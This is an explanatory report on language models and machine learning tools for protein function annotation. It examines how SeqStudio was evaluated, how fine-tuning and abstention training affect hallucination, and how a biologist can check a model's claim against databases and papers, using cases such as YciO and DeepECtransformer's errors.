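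Liu and colleagues ran SeqStudio on all of Swiss-Prot and report that its output was over 91 per cent consistent with the curated entries. They counted a field as consistent if it was fully or partly correct, so a system could reach 91 per cent with 85 per cent of fields fully correct and 6 per cent partly correct, or with 50 per cent fully correct and 41 per cent partly correct. The second system would be much less useful to someone who needs an enzyme's exact substrate.

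The researchers removed each protein from its own search results so that SeqStudio could not copy its entry, but they left in its close relatives. The copying test by Wu, Liu and colleagues showed that the nearest relative often has the same description word for word. UniProt's curators also base UniRule's rules on Swiss-Prot entries, which adds to the overlap. The 91 per cent therefore partly measures how well SeqStudio reproduces UniProt's existing inferences. That is useful to many users, but it is weaker evidence of how SeqStudio performs on proteins whose relatives nobody has studied.

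Consistency was also over 91 per cent for 130,598 proteins whose Swiss-Prot entries filled three or fewer of the six fields. Liu and colleagues consider this a sign that SeqStudio synthesises evidence instead of repeating the database. But the comparison could use only the fields that curators had filled, which may well be the easier ones. It didn't test the three or more fields left blank in each entry, where SeqStudio's answers would be most useful.

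### What each tool contributed

Liu and colleagues also measured consistency with different sets of tools. They started with DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model, and gave it only the sequence. These are the results for the two fields that depended most on combining evidence:

| Evidence given to the model | Enzyme information | Pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence only | 4.54 per cent | 0.82 per cent |
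| BLAST and UniRule | 63.19 per cent | 77.60 per cent |
| All five tools | 80.27 per cent | 89.41 per cent |

For pathways, consistency was 25.51 per cent with BLAST alone and 54.09 per cent with UniRule alone, so each supplied something the other lacked. For protein family, InterProScan alone gave 92.98 per cent, and adding BLAST and UniRule raised this only to 93.37. A family is largely defined by its domain signatures, so someone who needs only the family can run InterProScan without the language model. TMHMM helped most with location, raising consistency from 93.94 to 96.94 per cent.

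The rise from 4.54 to 80.27 per cent doesn't show how much tools add for a named protein. In the model-only baseline, the model was given an amino-acid sequence without the protein's name, so the baseline doesn't measure what the model remembers about named proteins. In Saadi and Wang's drug experiment, a model that often answered correctly from a drug's name almost never did so from its chemical structure. Liu and colleagues would have needed another baseline that gave the model the protein's name and species.

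The sequence-only model also reached 61.45 per cent on location. This may be because a few locations are very common, so a model can often be right, or partly right, by naming one of them. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that papers often mention proteins together with their locations, but the model had no protein name to connect with those papers.

In another experiment, researchers withheld the names of seven well-studied multidomain proteins, including Cas9, the bacterial enzyme that laboratories use to edit genes. Given only the sequences, the language model identified none of them and called Cas9 a kinase. InterProScan alone was enough to identify five, and SeqStudio described all seven correctly.

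SeqStudio's description of Cas9 went beyond the tool outputs. InterProScan listed the domains, but SeqStudio also explained which domain cuts which strand of DNA and what triggers the cutting. Liu and colleagues see this as reasoning from evidence, but the model may equally have recognised Cas9 from its domains and recalled the mechanism from the many papers about it. If so, the explanation was correct because Cas9 is well known. For an obscure protein, the model could invent a mechanism to accompany a real list of domains, and the links to tool outputs would make it look well supported. Repeating the test on proteins whose mechanisms were published only after the model's training would help separate the two explanations.

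### False evidence and missing evidence

Tool outputs can mislead a model too. Liu and colleagues collected 1,209 microbial rhodopsins, light-sensitive membrane proteins, and made 1,600 decoys by joining random fragments of real ones. The decoys resemble real rhodopsins over short stretches but lack their overall architecture.

| Method | Real rhodopsins accepted | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|
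| SeqStudio | 88.4 per cent | 13.8 per cent |
| InterProScan | 64.4 per cent | 61.5 per cent |
| BLAST | 48.1 per cent | 13.3 per cent |

SeqStudio did best overall because it could combine the results, for example by checking whether a sequence had all seven membrane-crossing segments and the site that binds the light-absorbing molecule. BLAST rejected decoys equally well but missed more than half of the real proteins at the researchers' cutoffs. SeqStudio still accepted about 220 decoys. A correct signature in part of a sequence is evidence, but it doesn't show that the whole protein works.

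At the other extreme, 99 test proteins had no detectable relatives in Swiss-Prot, so SeqStudio had to rely mainly on their shapes. Liu and colleagues found ten pairs with similar shapes but very different sequences, and SeqStudio described the members of each pair in similar terms. But the researchers compared the descriptions with each other and not with experimental results, so both members of a pair could have the same wrong description.

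### SeqStudio as a judge

In the judging test described at the start of the report, SeqStudio and the human experts gave the same score to 96.25 per cent of the 3,600 answers, although only the experts had the answer key. Their average scores for the twelve models were also closely correlated (0.98).

Both figures might look worse on another set of answers, because the experts gave most of these a −1 and agreement is easy to reach when one score dominates. If 90 per cent of the answers were wrong, for example, a judge that called everything wrong would agree with the experts 90 per cent of the time. SeqStudio's 135 disagreements would also matter much more if they fell mainly on the 360 answers that were at least partly right. The number of correct answers SeqStudio rejected and the number of false ones it accepted would be more informative.

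The answer key also drew on the same kind of evidence as the judge, SeqStudio. Liu and colleagues based the key on GO terms and domain signatures from well-supported Swiss-Prot entries, and kept only answers that were consistent across several databases. SeqStudio finds the same signatures when it analyses the sequence. The test shows that SeqStudio can detect when a GMP reductase is mislabelled as a glutamate dehydrogenase, but not how it would judge a claim about a protein on which the databases contain no information or conflict.

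### What the confidence filter lets through

Liu and colleagues propose that experts review only the annotations to which SeqStudio gives a confidence below 0.8. On Swiss-Prot, 96.37 per cent of annotations reached that cutoff, and 91.99 per cent of those were consistent with the curated entry. For 10,000 annotations, this means:

- 363 go to an expert.
- 9,637 pass without review.
- About 8,865 of those that pass are consistent with Swiss-Prot.
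- About 770 of those that pass are inconsistent.

The filter catches only a small share of the inconsistent annotations. If 91 per cent of the 10,000 annotations were consistent before filtering, 900 were not, and the filter sent about 130 of those, or one in seven, to an expert. Raising the cutoff would catch more, but over 40 per cent of all annotations score 0.9 or less, so the experts' workload would grow quickly.

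A SeqStudio annotation that is inconsistent with Swiss-Prot may still be correct, because Swiss-Prot may be out of date. But the consistent annotations include partly correct answers, some of which may contain a false detail. The number of errors that pass could therefore be lower or higher than 770.

The claimed saving of 99.6 per cent rests on this filter. Liu and colleagues estimate that curating 10,000 proteins by hand takes 35 minutes each and costs $291,650, at $50 an hour. For SeqStudio they assume $8 of computing and two minutes of expert time for each of 700 flagged proteins. The table compares their estimate with two other plans at the same hourly rate:

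| Plan for 10,000 proteins | Expert hours | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curate every protein by hand | 5,833 | $291,650 | none |
| Review 700 for 2 minutes each | 23 | $1,173 | 99.6 per cent |
| Curate the same 700 for 35 minutes each | 408 | $20,425 | 93.0 per cent |
| Review all 10,000 for 2 minutes each | 333 | $16,675 | 94.3 per cent |

Two minutes each seems optimistic for the flagged proteins, because they have the weakest or most contradictory evidence, but the saving stays above 90 per cent even if each one gets the full 35 minutes. The larger problem is that the two prices aren't directly comparable, since the first plan pays for an expert to look at every protein and the second doesn't. Reviewing every protein briefly would cost about 14 times as much as Liu and colleagues' plan, but it would give someone a chance to notice the errors in confident annotations.

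The cost table also counts proteins, while the filter counts annotations. SeqStudio typically fills five or six fields per protein. At the same error rate, 10,000 proteins with five fields each would have nearly 3,900 inconsistent annotations that nobody reviews. One doubtful field could be enough to flag a protein, which may also explain why 7 per cent of proteins in the table go to an expert when fewer than 4 per cent of annotations fall below the cutoff.

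Liu and colleagues then applied SeqStudio to 19.42 million proteins from TrEMBL, most of which had very little annotation. Over 96 per cent of the new annotations again scored at least 0.8. One would expect lower confidence for less studied proteins, so the similar share is a reason for caution. Nobody has shown that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for these proteins as for those in Swiss-Prot, where the researchers could check it against curated entries. If high-scoring annotations were inconsistent at the same rate as in Swiss-Prot, five fields per protein would give about 7.5 million inconsistent annotations above the cutoff.

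Curators could measure the error rate directly by checking a random sample of the annotations that pass. If the true rate were 8 per cent, an estimate from 300 annotations would usually be within about three percentage points of it. Checking them at 35 minutes each would take 175 hours and cost $8,750, much less than correcting millions of entries later.

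## Training a model on protein facts, and training it to decline

Developers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some do this to add knowledge about proteins, and others to make the model abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Adding knowledge can make the model less likely to abstain, because a model trained only on specific answers learns to give them even when it doesn't know.

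### Joining a sequence encoder to a language model

A protein-text model takes a protein and a question and writes an answer in ordinary language. To read the amino-acid sequence, developers add an encoder, a separate network trained only on proteins. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ProteinGPT*, describe a simple version of this design:

1. One encoder turns the sequence into lists of numbers, and another does the same for the protein's three-dimensional structure.
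2. A small layer, called a projection, converts these numbers into the form in which the language model represents its own tokens.
3. The language model receives the converted numbers followed by the question, and writes the answer.

They first trained the projection on 132,092 proteins with descriptions from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. They then fine-tuned the system on questions and answers that GPT-4o had generated from those descriptions.

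Long proteins are represented by more numbers than short ones, so Jararweh, Macaulay and colleagues (2025) added a component in *Protein2Text* that compresses any sequence into 128 tokens. When they gave the language model a single token per protein instead, the ROUGE-L score of its answers fell from 0.288 to 0.224.

Evolla, the largest of these models at 80 billion parameters, leaves the encoder and the language model unchanged and trains only the parts that connect them. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Molecular Language of Proteins with Evolla*, trained it on 546 million questions and answers about 41.8 million proteins. Of those proteins, 569,000 came from Swiss-Prot. The rest came from TrEMBL, and a program called ProTrek predicted their annotations, so the "correct" answer in training was a prediction for more than 98 per cent of the proteins. A language model then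 turned the annotations into answers, and a reader would have trouble telling which were based on predictions and which on measurements.

### What the developers report about false statements

Xiao and colleagues tested ProteinGPT on questions with one-word answers, such as whether something is true or how many separate molecules a structure contains. The best versions got about 80 per cent right. They argue that the protein encoders reduce hallucination by tying answers to real data, but they also list hallucination as a limitation and suggest adding confidence scores.

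Jararweh and colleagues report that Protein2Text sometimes gives a wrong answer confidently when it should express doubt. They found another case in which a score for shared wording hid errors. One benchmark uses sentences with fixed wording and blanks for the facts, and an answer that left every blank empty still scored high. A rival model trained on those sentences beat Protein2Text on that score but did worse when both had to choose a protein's location from three options.

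To reduce false statements, Zhou and colleagues had Evolla write several answers to a question and had a GPT model score them against reference data. They then trained Evolla to favor the higher-scoring answers. This training can favor abstention only if Evolla writes an answer that abstains and the GPT model scores it above a plausible false one. They also let Evolla search Swiss-Prot, and in one version it made a first guess before searching. The guess could help it find more relevant records, but a wrong guess could lead the search to the wrong protein.

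Laboratory experiments confirmed some of Evolla's suggestions. An enzyme it picked out from a deep-sea bacterium completely broke down films of PET plastic within seven days. In yeast lacking the protein Vps4, four archaeal proteins that Evolla helped identify reduced the share of cells with a particular defect from about 70 to 20 per cent. The model can suggest experiments worth doing, but the researchers tested only promising candidates, so these successes don't show how often its other answers are false.

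*BioReason-Pro* (2026) trained a model on written-out reasoning about more than 130,000 proteins. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning, so any false steps in it became training data. According to the Arc Institute's announcement, 27 colleagues preferred the model's predictions to curated UniProt entries 79 per cent of the time. This is encouraging, but people may prefer a fuller description without knowing whether the extra details are true. The developers also found that the model performs worse when it has no similar proteins to refer to, which is when a user most needs it to abstain.

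### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the effects of teaching a model new facts this way. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions about people, places and organisations, such as "Where is Paris located?"

The researchers first tested what the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was right, they counted the fact as unknown.

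Then they fine-tuned separate copies of the model, each on one kind of fact, and tested them on other questions. They either stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, or continued until the model had learned every example. These are the percentages of test questions answered correctly:

| Facts used in fine-tuning | Stopped early | Trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 |
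| Most probable answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| Only the varied answers sometimes right | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| No answer ever right | 37.5 | 25.8 |

Learning the unknown facts damaged the model's recall of facts it had known well. On test questions it had always got right before, accuracy fell from 95.6 per cent with early stopping to 55.8 per cent at the end of training. Because the model had to answer every question, each failure was a false statement.

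Gekhman and colleagues also varied the proportion of known and unknown facts in the training set. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Each additional 10% of the training set made up of unknown facts the model had learned lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of this loss in accuracy.

The experiment used one model and short answers, but later work found a similar effect in other models. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They trained a small Qwen model on the facts about 2,000 of these people and kept the other 1,000 unknown to it.

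Fine-tuning the model on one attribute of people it didn't know, such as their universities, cut its accuracy on the same attribute of people it already knew by more than half. The drop was much smaller if the training set also included that attribute for some known people. A small number of examples could therefore do a lot of harm if every fact of that kind was new to the model.

Dang and colleagues traced the problem partly to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words as it writes. After learning new facts, the model gave less attention to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. The errors also spread to other questions with similar wording. In a test with reasoning questions, accuracy fell by about 17 per cent on those with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 7 per cent on those with the same meaning but different wording.

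Placing known facts at the end of training largely restored the model's accuracy. When these facts made up 20 per cent of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in at random worked less well.

If these results carry over to proteins, PubMed numbers and other arbitrary identifiers would be especially harmful training material, because nearly all of them are new to the model. Thousands of questions worded "What is the function of this protein?" could also help errors spread. By contrast, the model can learn to recognise a protein's family from its sequence. A description can therefore be new to the model without requiring a guess, so developers shouldn't simply remove every protein the model can't yet describe.

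Another option is to leave the model unchanged and put examples about similar proteins in the prompt. Chen and colleagues chose examples from about 80,000 questions and answers by how closely the protein sequence and question matched the user's. With these examples, general models did at least as well as fine-tuned protein models on ROUGE-L. But the examples came from Swiss-Prot, as did one of the three test collections, so some of the gain probably came from copying the description of a closely related protein.

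### Building examples of "I don't know"

Developers can teach a model to abstain by using the questions it gets wrong. They ask the model each question several times and compare its answers with a key. If it never answers correctly, they replace the correct answer in the training set with "I don't know". They keep the correct answers to questions the model can answer, so that it doesn't learn to decline everything.

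Gekhman and colleagues tried this with a training set in which half of the facts were unknown. They published the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those, which together imply these percentages of all test questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers, stopped early | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
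| Normal answers, trained to the end | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, trained to the end | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, training on the new labels reduced wrong answers by about 35 per 100 questions and right answers by about 7. Declining the same number of questions at random would have left the normally trained model with about 25 right answers and 34 wrong ones. The training had therefore taught the model to recognise many of the questions it would get wrong, though it still answered 22 per cent of all questions incorrectly.

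None of these questions was about biology, so the ratio of five errors removed for each right answer lost may not hold for proteins.

### Rewarding an abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In one common form, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

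Suppose a model is asked the same protein question ten times and gives 2 right answers, 7 wrong ones and 1 abstention. If right answers earn a point and everything else scores 0, the average is 0.2. The abstention is below average, so training discourages it just as much as a wrong answer. If wrong answers also lose a point, the average is (2 − 7)/10 = −0.5. The abstention still scores 0, which is now above average, so training encourages it.

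The table shows how far each answer is from the average, including for an easier question with 7 right answers, 2 wrong ones and 1 abstention:

| Answer | 2 right, no penalty | 2 right, 1-point penalty | 7 right, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.8 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Abstention | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

With the penalty, the same rule encourages the model to decline the hard question and answer the easy one, consistent with the 50 per cent guessing threshold given earlier.

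Rewarding a model for abstaining only works if it already abstains sometimes, since training can't reinforce an answer that never appears. Developers can first train the model on "I don't know" examples so that it does. They also need a reliable grader. If the grader marks every claim missing from Swiss-Prot as false, the model will learn to withhold true statements. Developers can calculate which answers a reward favours, but they have to test the trained model to find out how many correct answers it no longer gives.

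### The trade-off on 100 protein questions

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 100 questions about proteins, and its developers then try two kinds of abstention training:

| | Before | After training A | After training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 50 | 21 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 | 15 |
| Abstained | 5 | 35 | 64 |
| Right, among answers given | 58 per cent | 77 per cent | 58 per cent |
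| Total score, with −1 for wrong | 15 | 35 | 6 |

Both kinds of training cut the error rate from 40 to 15 per cent, so the error rate alone does not show which is better. Training A worked mostly by making the model decline questions it would have got wrong. Training B made the model answer less often, but its answers were no more reliable than before.

Accuracy among the answers given can mislead as well, because a model that answers one question correctly and declines the other 99 scores 100 per cent. A tester should therefore report the number of correct answers, wrong answers and declined questions. Training A is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.2 points, while training B is an improvement only if the penalty is more than 1.36 points.

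If training A turned 5 of the 55 right answers into abstentions, the true share of right answers lost could be anywhere from about 3 to 20 per cent, so measuring it precisely takes more than 100 questions. All five may also concern little-studied proteins, for which correct answers are hardest to find elsewhere.

A model can also reduce its errors by becoming vague. When Jararweh and colleagues asked BioMedGPT, another protein-text model, about an enzyme that makes nitric oxide, it replied, "May be involved in the regulation of cell proliferation". Pavlyshenko and Pavlyshenko saw their Ministral model fall back on the same sentence. A tester who counts such answers as neither right nor wrong should report them separately from abstentions.

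Li and Bromberg's *ProtTale* comes closer to abstention training for proteins. Their model writes a description and estimates how reliable it is, so users can discard doubtful ones. On 1,031 proteins unlike those in its training data, the share of confident descriptions that matched the reference rose from 26.5 to 44.4 per cent with a simple filter, and to 90 per cent with a finer score.

The filter's usefulness depends on how many descriptions it keeps. If 26.5 per cent of all the descriptions were correct, there would be 273 correct ones. A filter that kept 300 descriptions, 270 of them correct, would be 90 per cent accurate and lose only three correct descriptions. One that kept 20, 18 of them correct, would also be 90 per cent accurate but would lose 255.

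### Difficulties specific to proteins

Developers often build training questions from text that contains the answers, so few of the questions are unanswerable. Some are also about facts that a protein's sequence doesn't reveal. One example from Jararweh and colleagues is a question about how a protein's level changes in people with obesity and insulin resistance. Protein2Text correctly answered that it is lower, but so did Llama 3 without any protein training, and a guess between "higher" and "lower" has a good chance of being right. Training on such questions may teach a model to guess from their wording.

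Citations are an extreme case, as the invented PubMed numbers in the Ministral study showed. Xiao and colleagues left citations out of ProteinGPT's training data because few datasets link individual claims to the right papers, and they feared unreliable links would lead to inaccurate answers. As a result, ProteinGPT's users can't trace a claim to its source.

Examples whose correct answer is "unknown" are scarce, and blank database fields can't supply them because a field may be blank even when the answer is known. "I don't know" and "nobody has established this" are also different answers. "I don't know" is right for a well-studied protein that the model hasn't learned about, until a later version learns the fact. Someone has to search the literature to confirm that nobody has established a fact, and a new experiment can make that answer out of date.

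Even finding the questions a model gets wrong is harder for proteins. Gekhman and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly, which works for the name of a country. But a correct description of a protein's function would rarely match Swiss-Prot word for word, so the same rule would label nearly every protein as unknown, and a model trained on those labels would learn to decline almost everything. Developers need a grader that compares meanings, and they should check it before training on its labels.

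Developers can easily create extra examples for training a model to decline by inventing protein names and shuffling sequences. But a model could learn to spot these fakes and still invent functions for real proteins that nobody has studied. Developers who use such examples should therefore test the model on real proteins, both uncharacterized and well studied.

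## Checking an answer by hand before it enters a paper or a database

A chatbot's wrong answer misleads one person at first, but once someone copies it into a paper or a database, other people and programs reuse it, and few will check where it came from. A biologist can catch many such errors beforehand by comparing the answer with database entries, papers and what is known about the organism.

### One answer about YciO

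Suppose a language model gives this answer about YciO, a protein of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*: "YciO is an L-threonylcarbamoyladenylate synthase (EC 2.7.7.87). Experiments have shown that it makes the precursor of t6A, a modified building block of transfer RNA." The wording is invented, but a neural network did assign this EC number to YciO. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked that prediction and 452 others in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, and their evidence on YciO illustrates each step of a check.

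The check starts with the species and the accession. YciO from *E. coli* has the accession P0AFR4. The same protein in *Shigella flexneri*, a close relative, has its own entry, P0AFR6, and an experimental result for one doesn't automatically hold for the other.

The next step is to split the answer into claims that could be true or false separately. Here there are three:

- YciO can catalyse the reaction.
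- YciO does this job in the living cell.
- Experiments support both statements.

The biologist then looks for each claim in the UniProt entry and reads the claim's evidence code. In August 2024 the entry's name was "Uncharacterized protein YciO" and it had no EC number, so it supported none of the three claims. Missing information doesn't refute them either, so the biologist next checks the literature.

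If the answer cites a paper, the biologist opens it and checks that it covers the right protein in the right species and that its results support the claim. If there is no citation, the biologist can use PaperBLAST to search for papers about the protein and its relatives. The relevant paper here is *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers*, which introduced the neural network and reported laboratory tests of three of its predictions. One prediction concerned YciO, which made the expected product in a test tube.

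The first claim is therefore true, but the rate was very low. YciO made 0.14 nanomoles per litre per minute. TsaC, the established *E. coli* enzyme for this reaction, is 20,000 times as fast, making 2.8 micromoles per litre per minute at the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions.

YciO and TsaC belong to the same Pfam family, PF01300, so a domain signature confirms the family but can't be used to distinguish them. They also share most of the amino acids at the active site, where the reaction takes place. Elsewhere on the surface, YciO proteins have a positively charged patch that TsaC proteins lack.

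The last check is whether the organism has the pathway and whether another protein already does the job. *E. coli* makes t6A, but TsaC carries out this step of the pathway, and experiments in living cells have shown that YciO doesn't have the same function. In many species the *yciO* gene sits near *rnm*, the gene for an enzyme that trims ribosomal RNA. Neighbouring genes in bacteria often work together, and the charged patch looks suited to binding RNA. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that YciO has something to do with ribosomal RNA, but nobody has established what it does.

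A biologist could safely write that YciO is a paralog of TsaC, that it weakly catalyses the same reaction in a test tube, and that its role in the cell is unknown. The model was wrong about the role, although a real experiment seemed to support its answer.

Different errors show up at different steps:

| Error | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about another species | A pig protein's function given for the human protein | Species and accession |
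| Unsupported detail in a true answer | An extra role in assembling Complex I | Looking up each claim separately |
| Inference presented as an experiment | "Experiments show" for a statement copied from a relative | Evidence code |
| Invented or irrelevant citation | A PubMed number that leads to a paper on another subject | Opening the paper |
| Wrong family | A transport protein called a histidine kinase | Domain signatures |
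| Wrong member of the right family | YciO treated as a second TsaC | Papers that compare the two proteins |
| Reaction with no pathway | An enzyme for a molecule the organism doesn't make | Pathway databases |

Software like GeneAgent can do some of the lookups, but someone still has to judge whether a test-tube result applies to the cell. A person with many answers to check may want to check the pathway first, because one search can rule out an answer without reading a paper.

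### The same checks on 453 enzyme predictions

The neural network, DeepECtransformer, is not a chatbot. It takes an amino-acid sequence and returns an EC number, and it can't write a sentence or cite a paper. Its developers reported EC numbers for 464 *E. coli* genes that had no annotation. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues examined 453 of the predictions one by one, using UniProt, PaperBLAST and several other databases:

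| Result | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 | 30 per cent |
| Correct, but less precise than UniProt | 27 | 6 per cent |
| Correct and new | 3 | 0.7 per cent |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9 per cent |
| Refuted by published evidence | 119 | 26 per cent |
| Wrongly repeats an EC number given to other proteins | 126 | 28 per cent |

Counting all the correct predictions gives 37 per cent, which makes the network look more useful than it was. UniProt already had 136 of the functions, 121 of them with the same EC number. Of those, 87 per cent were in the database version that supplied the training data, so the network had probably seen the answers.

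Only 290 predictions went beyond what UniProt contained. Of these, 3 were correct, 42 were uncertain and 245 (84 per cent) were wrong.

Basic facts about *E. coli* exposed many of the errors. The network predicted that the protein YjhQ was a mycothiol synthase, but *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol and lacks the other genes of the pathway. It assigned YrhB a reaction that another protein, QueD, already carries out. Bacteria without a working *queD* gene lack that activity, so YrhB evidently doesn't supply it. This kind of evidence is strong but not conclusive, because a second enzyme could be switched off under the experimental conditions.

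The repeated EC numbers look more like the result of a bias in the network. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, which are common in bacteria, but none of the 12 resembles any histidine kinase family. Experiments have confirmed a different function for eight of them, including FepE, which helps transport iron. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when the network can't extract useful information from a sequence, it defaults to labels that are frequent in its training data.

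They also estimated how much each amino acid contributed to a prediction. In correct predictions, a few positions had a large influence, often ones known to matter for the reaction. In wrong predictions, the influence was close to zero along the whole sequence. Developers could use this pattern to flag doubtful predictions, but chat service users have no access to it.

Even a positive laboratory test didn't always confirm the network's prediction. All three proteins showed the predicted activity in a test tube, but the prediction for YciO was rejected. The prediction for YjdM remains uncertain. The protein broke down phosphonoacetate, but earlier work suggests that *E. coli* doesn't have this activity, and in most other species the gene isn't near genes for similar compounds. Only the prediction for YgfF held up, and the protein's family supports it too.

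None of this shows how often a chatbot is wrong. The 453 proteins were among the hardest in the genome, and a language model's training data may include the fact that *E. coli* doesn't make mycothiol. But the same checks work for any claim about a protein's function, whatever system produced it. Language models also share the network's main weaknesses. They can confuse paralogs, fall back on common functions and give specific answers without evidence.

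### Invented references in published papers

Many people evidently don't open the papers they cite. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large literature indexes for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references always fail to match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured the failure rate before chatbots came into wide use and counted only later failures above that rate.

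By August 2025 the excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. The estimate for 2025 across the four collections studied was 146,932 invented references. The method can't identify which individual references are invented.

If 0.27 per cent of references are invented, seven papers with 50 references each would contain about one invented reference in total. Zhao and colleagues found that the invented references were spread thinly across many papers instead of concentrated in a few. A reader therefore can't assume that a reference is real because the rest of the list looks sound.

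Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3 per cent of the invented references were still there.

The count covers only titles that don't exist, so it would miss PubMed IDs like those the Ministral model invented, which usually lead to real papers. The number of references that don't support the claim next to them must be higher.

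*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models. When nobody asked for citations, the models gave no formal ones in 3,030 answers, so the invented ones came from requests for references. Accuracy rose from 16.5 to 95.6 per cent when at least three models gave the same citation. Checking for agreement between models can quickly filter out papers that don't exist, but it can't show that a paper supports a particular claim about a protein. It is safer to search PubMed for the claim and cite only papers that someone has read.

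*Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs* (Auslander, 2026) is written specifically for computational biologists. It is one researcher's perspective, published in *PLOS Computational Biology* in October 2026, so it is advice and not journal policy. Auslander points out that wet-lab biologists and clinicians with little computational training can now use advanced methods whose results feed directly into their conclusions. The results may look reasonable but be wrong, and it can be hard to tell where the information came from.

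It helps to keep a short record of each claim, with the accession, the database release, the evidence code, the paper, the passage that supports the claim, the model used and the name of the person who checked it. If a claim later turns out to be wrong, the records show which other statements came from the same source.

### When the database is wrong

A careful check can still confirm a false answer if the database contains the same error. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates that from less than 0.5 to 15 per cent of proteins in UniProt have annotations directly supported by experiments. Most of the others have functions inferred from similar sequences.

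Checking an answer against database annotations works badly for protein families with many paralogs. Studies have reported that annotation software that ignores differences between paralogs can assign the wrong function to as many as 80 per cent of a family's members, and that such errors have increased over time. The 80 per cent figure describes the worst cases, not the average for any database.

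Errors spread because one inference can become the basis for the next. Suppose software copies a function between proteins whenever half of their amino acids match. It copies a function from protein A to protein B, and later from B to C. If the differences fall at random positions, A and C match at only about a quarter of their amino acids, too few for a reliable inference. The software wouldn't have copied the function directly from A to C, but C's entry now has it. If A's function was wrong, correcting A's entry doesn't necessarily correct B's or C's.

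*Functional annotation of a divergent genome using sequence and structure-based similarity* (Svedberg, Winiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a likely case in *Vairimorpha necatrix*, a parasite that infects moths. One of the parasite's proteins was most similar to two database proteins, both named "Ribosomal protein l24e". But the researchers already knew the parasite's ribosomal proteins from the ribosome's structure, and this protein wasn't one of them. Its predicted shape instead matched a protein involved in cell division.

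The two matching entries came from *Vairimorpha ceranae* and *Nosema ceranae*, two names for the same honeybee parasite, so they were probably one mistake recorded twice rather than independent support for the protein's name. When several entries agree, the biologist should check whether any of them is based on an experiment, and count entries that copy from each other as one piece of evidence.

Databases also lack some published facts. As of April 2024, the pathway database KEGG listed the function of CT_611, a protein from the bacterium *Chlamydia*, but UniProt didn't. The database BioCyc recorded an enzyme's function for one species of archaea, but nobody had extended that annotation to the same enzyme in related species. Searching a second database is therefore worthwhile before writing that a protein's function is unknown.

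### How UniProt names proteins with ProtNLM

According to EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*, more than 50 million of UniProt's roughly 200 million proteins were labelled as uncharacterized before Google used ProtNLM, its protein-naming model, to name them. Until then, UniProt had no name to check for these proteins.

In UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022), Andreea Gane, one of ProtNLM's developers, compares the model to machine translation, with an amino-acid sequence as the input and a protein name as the output. Her team trained it on names from Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, after removing or standardising those they considered unsuitable. Some errors from TrEMBL's automatic annotation may have remained in the training data.

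*Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* summarises the developers' evaluation of ProtNLM on proteins that already had names. The model matched the existing name exactly for 57 per cent of them. Curators examined a sample of the rest, which led to an estimate that another 35 per cent were also correct. For the remaining 8 per cent there was no evidence either way. The model probably does worse on uncharacterized proteins, because many of them have no well-studied relatives.

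The developers ran ProtNLM on 56 million uncharacterized proteins, and UniProt adopted 49 million of the names. Svedberg and colleagues report that UniProt excludes names with a model score below 0.2. The score is the probability the model assigns to that exact wording, not the probability that the name is correct. If a protein has five equally good names, each might score only 0.2. A low cutoff therefore makes sense, but it also admits weak guesses.

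The protein names that ProtNLM predicts appear in TrEMBL, and UniProt lets users list them all. The developers also released a tool that shows the score and the model's ten best names for a protein. Another tool searches for the predicted name in the protein's entry and in the entries of related proteins. A match in a related entry is only weak support if that entry's name also came from software.

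Later versions of ProtNLM also take the organism as input, which makes them less likely to call a protein a "capsid protein", part of a virus's shell, when it comes from an organism that isn't a virus. This is a simple form of checking whether the organism could have such a protein at all, which is how the YjhQ error was exposed.

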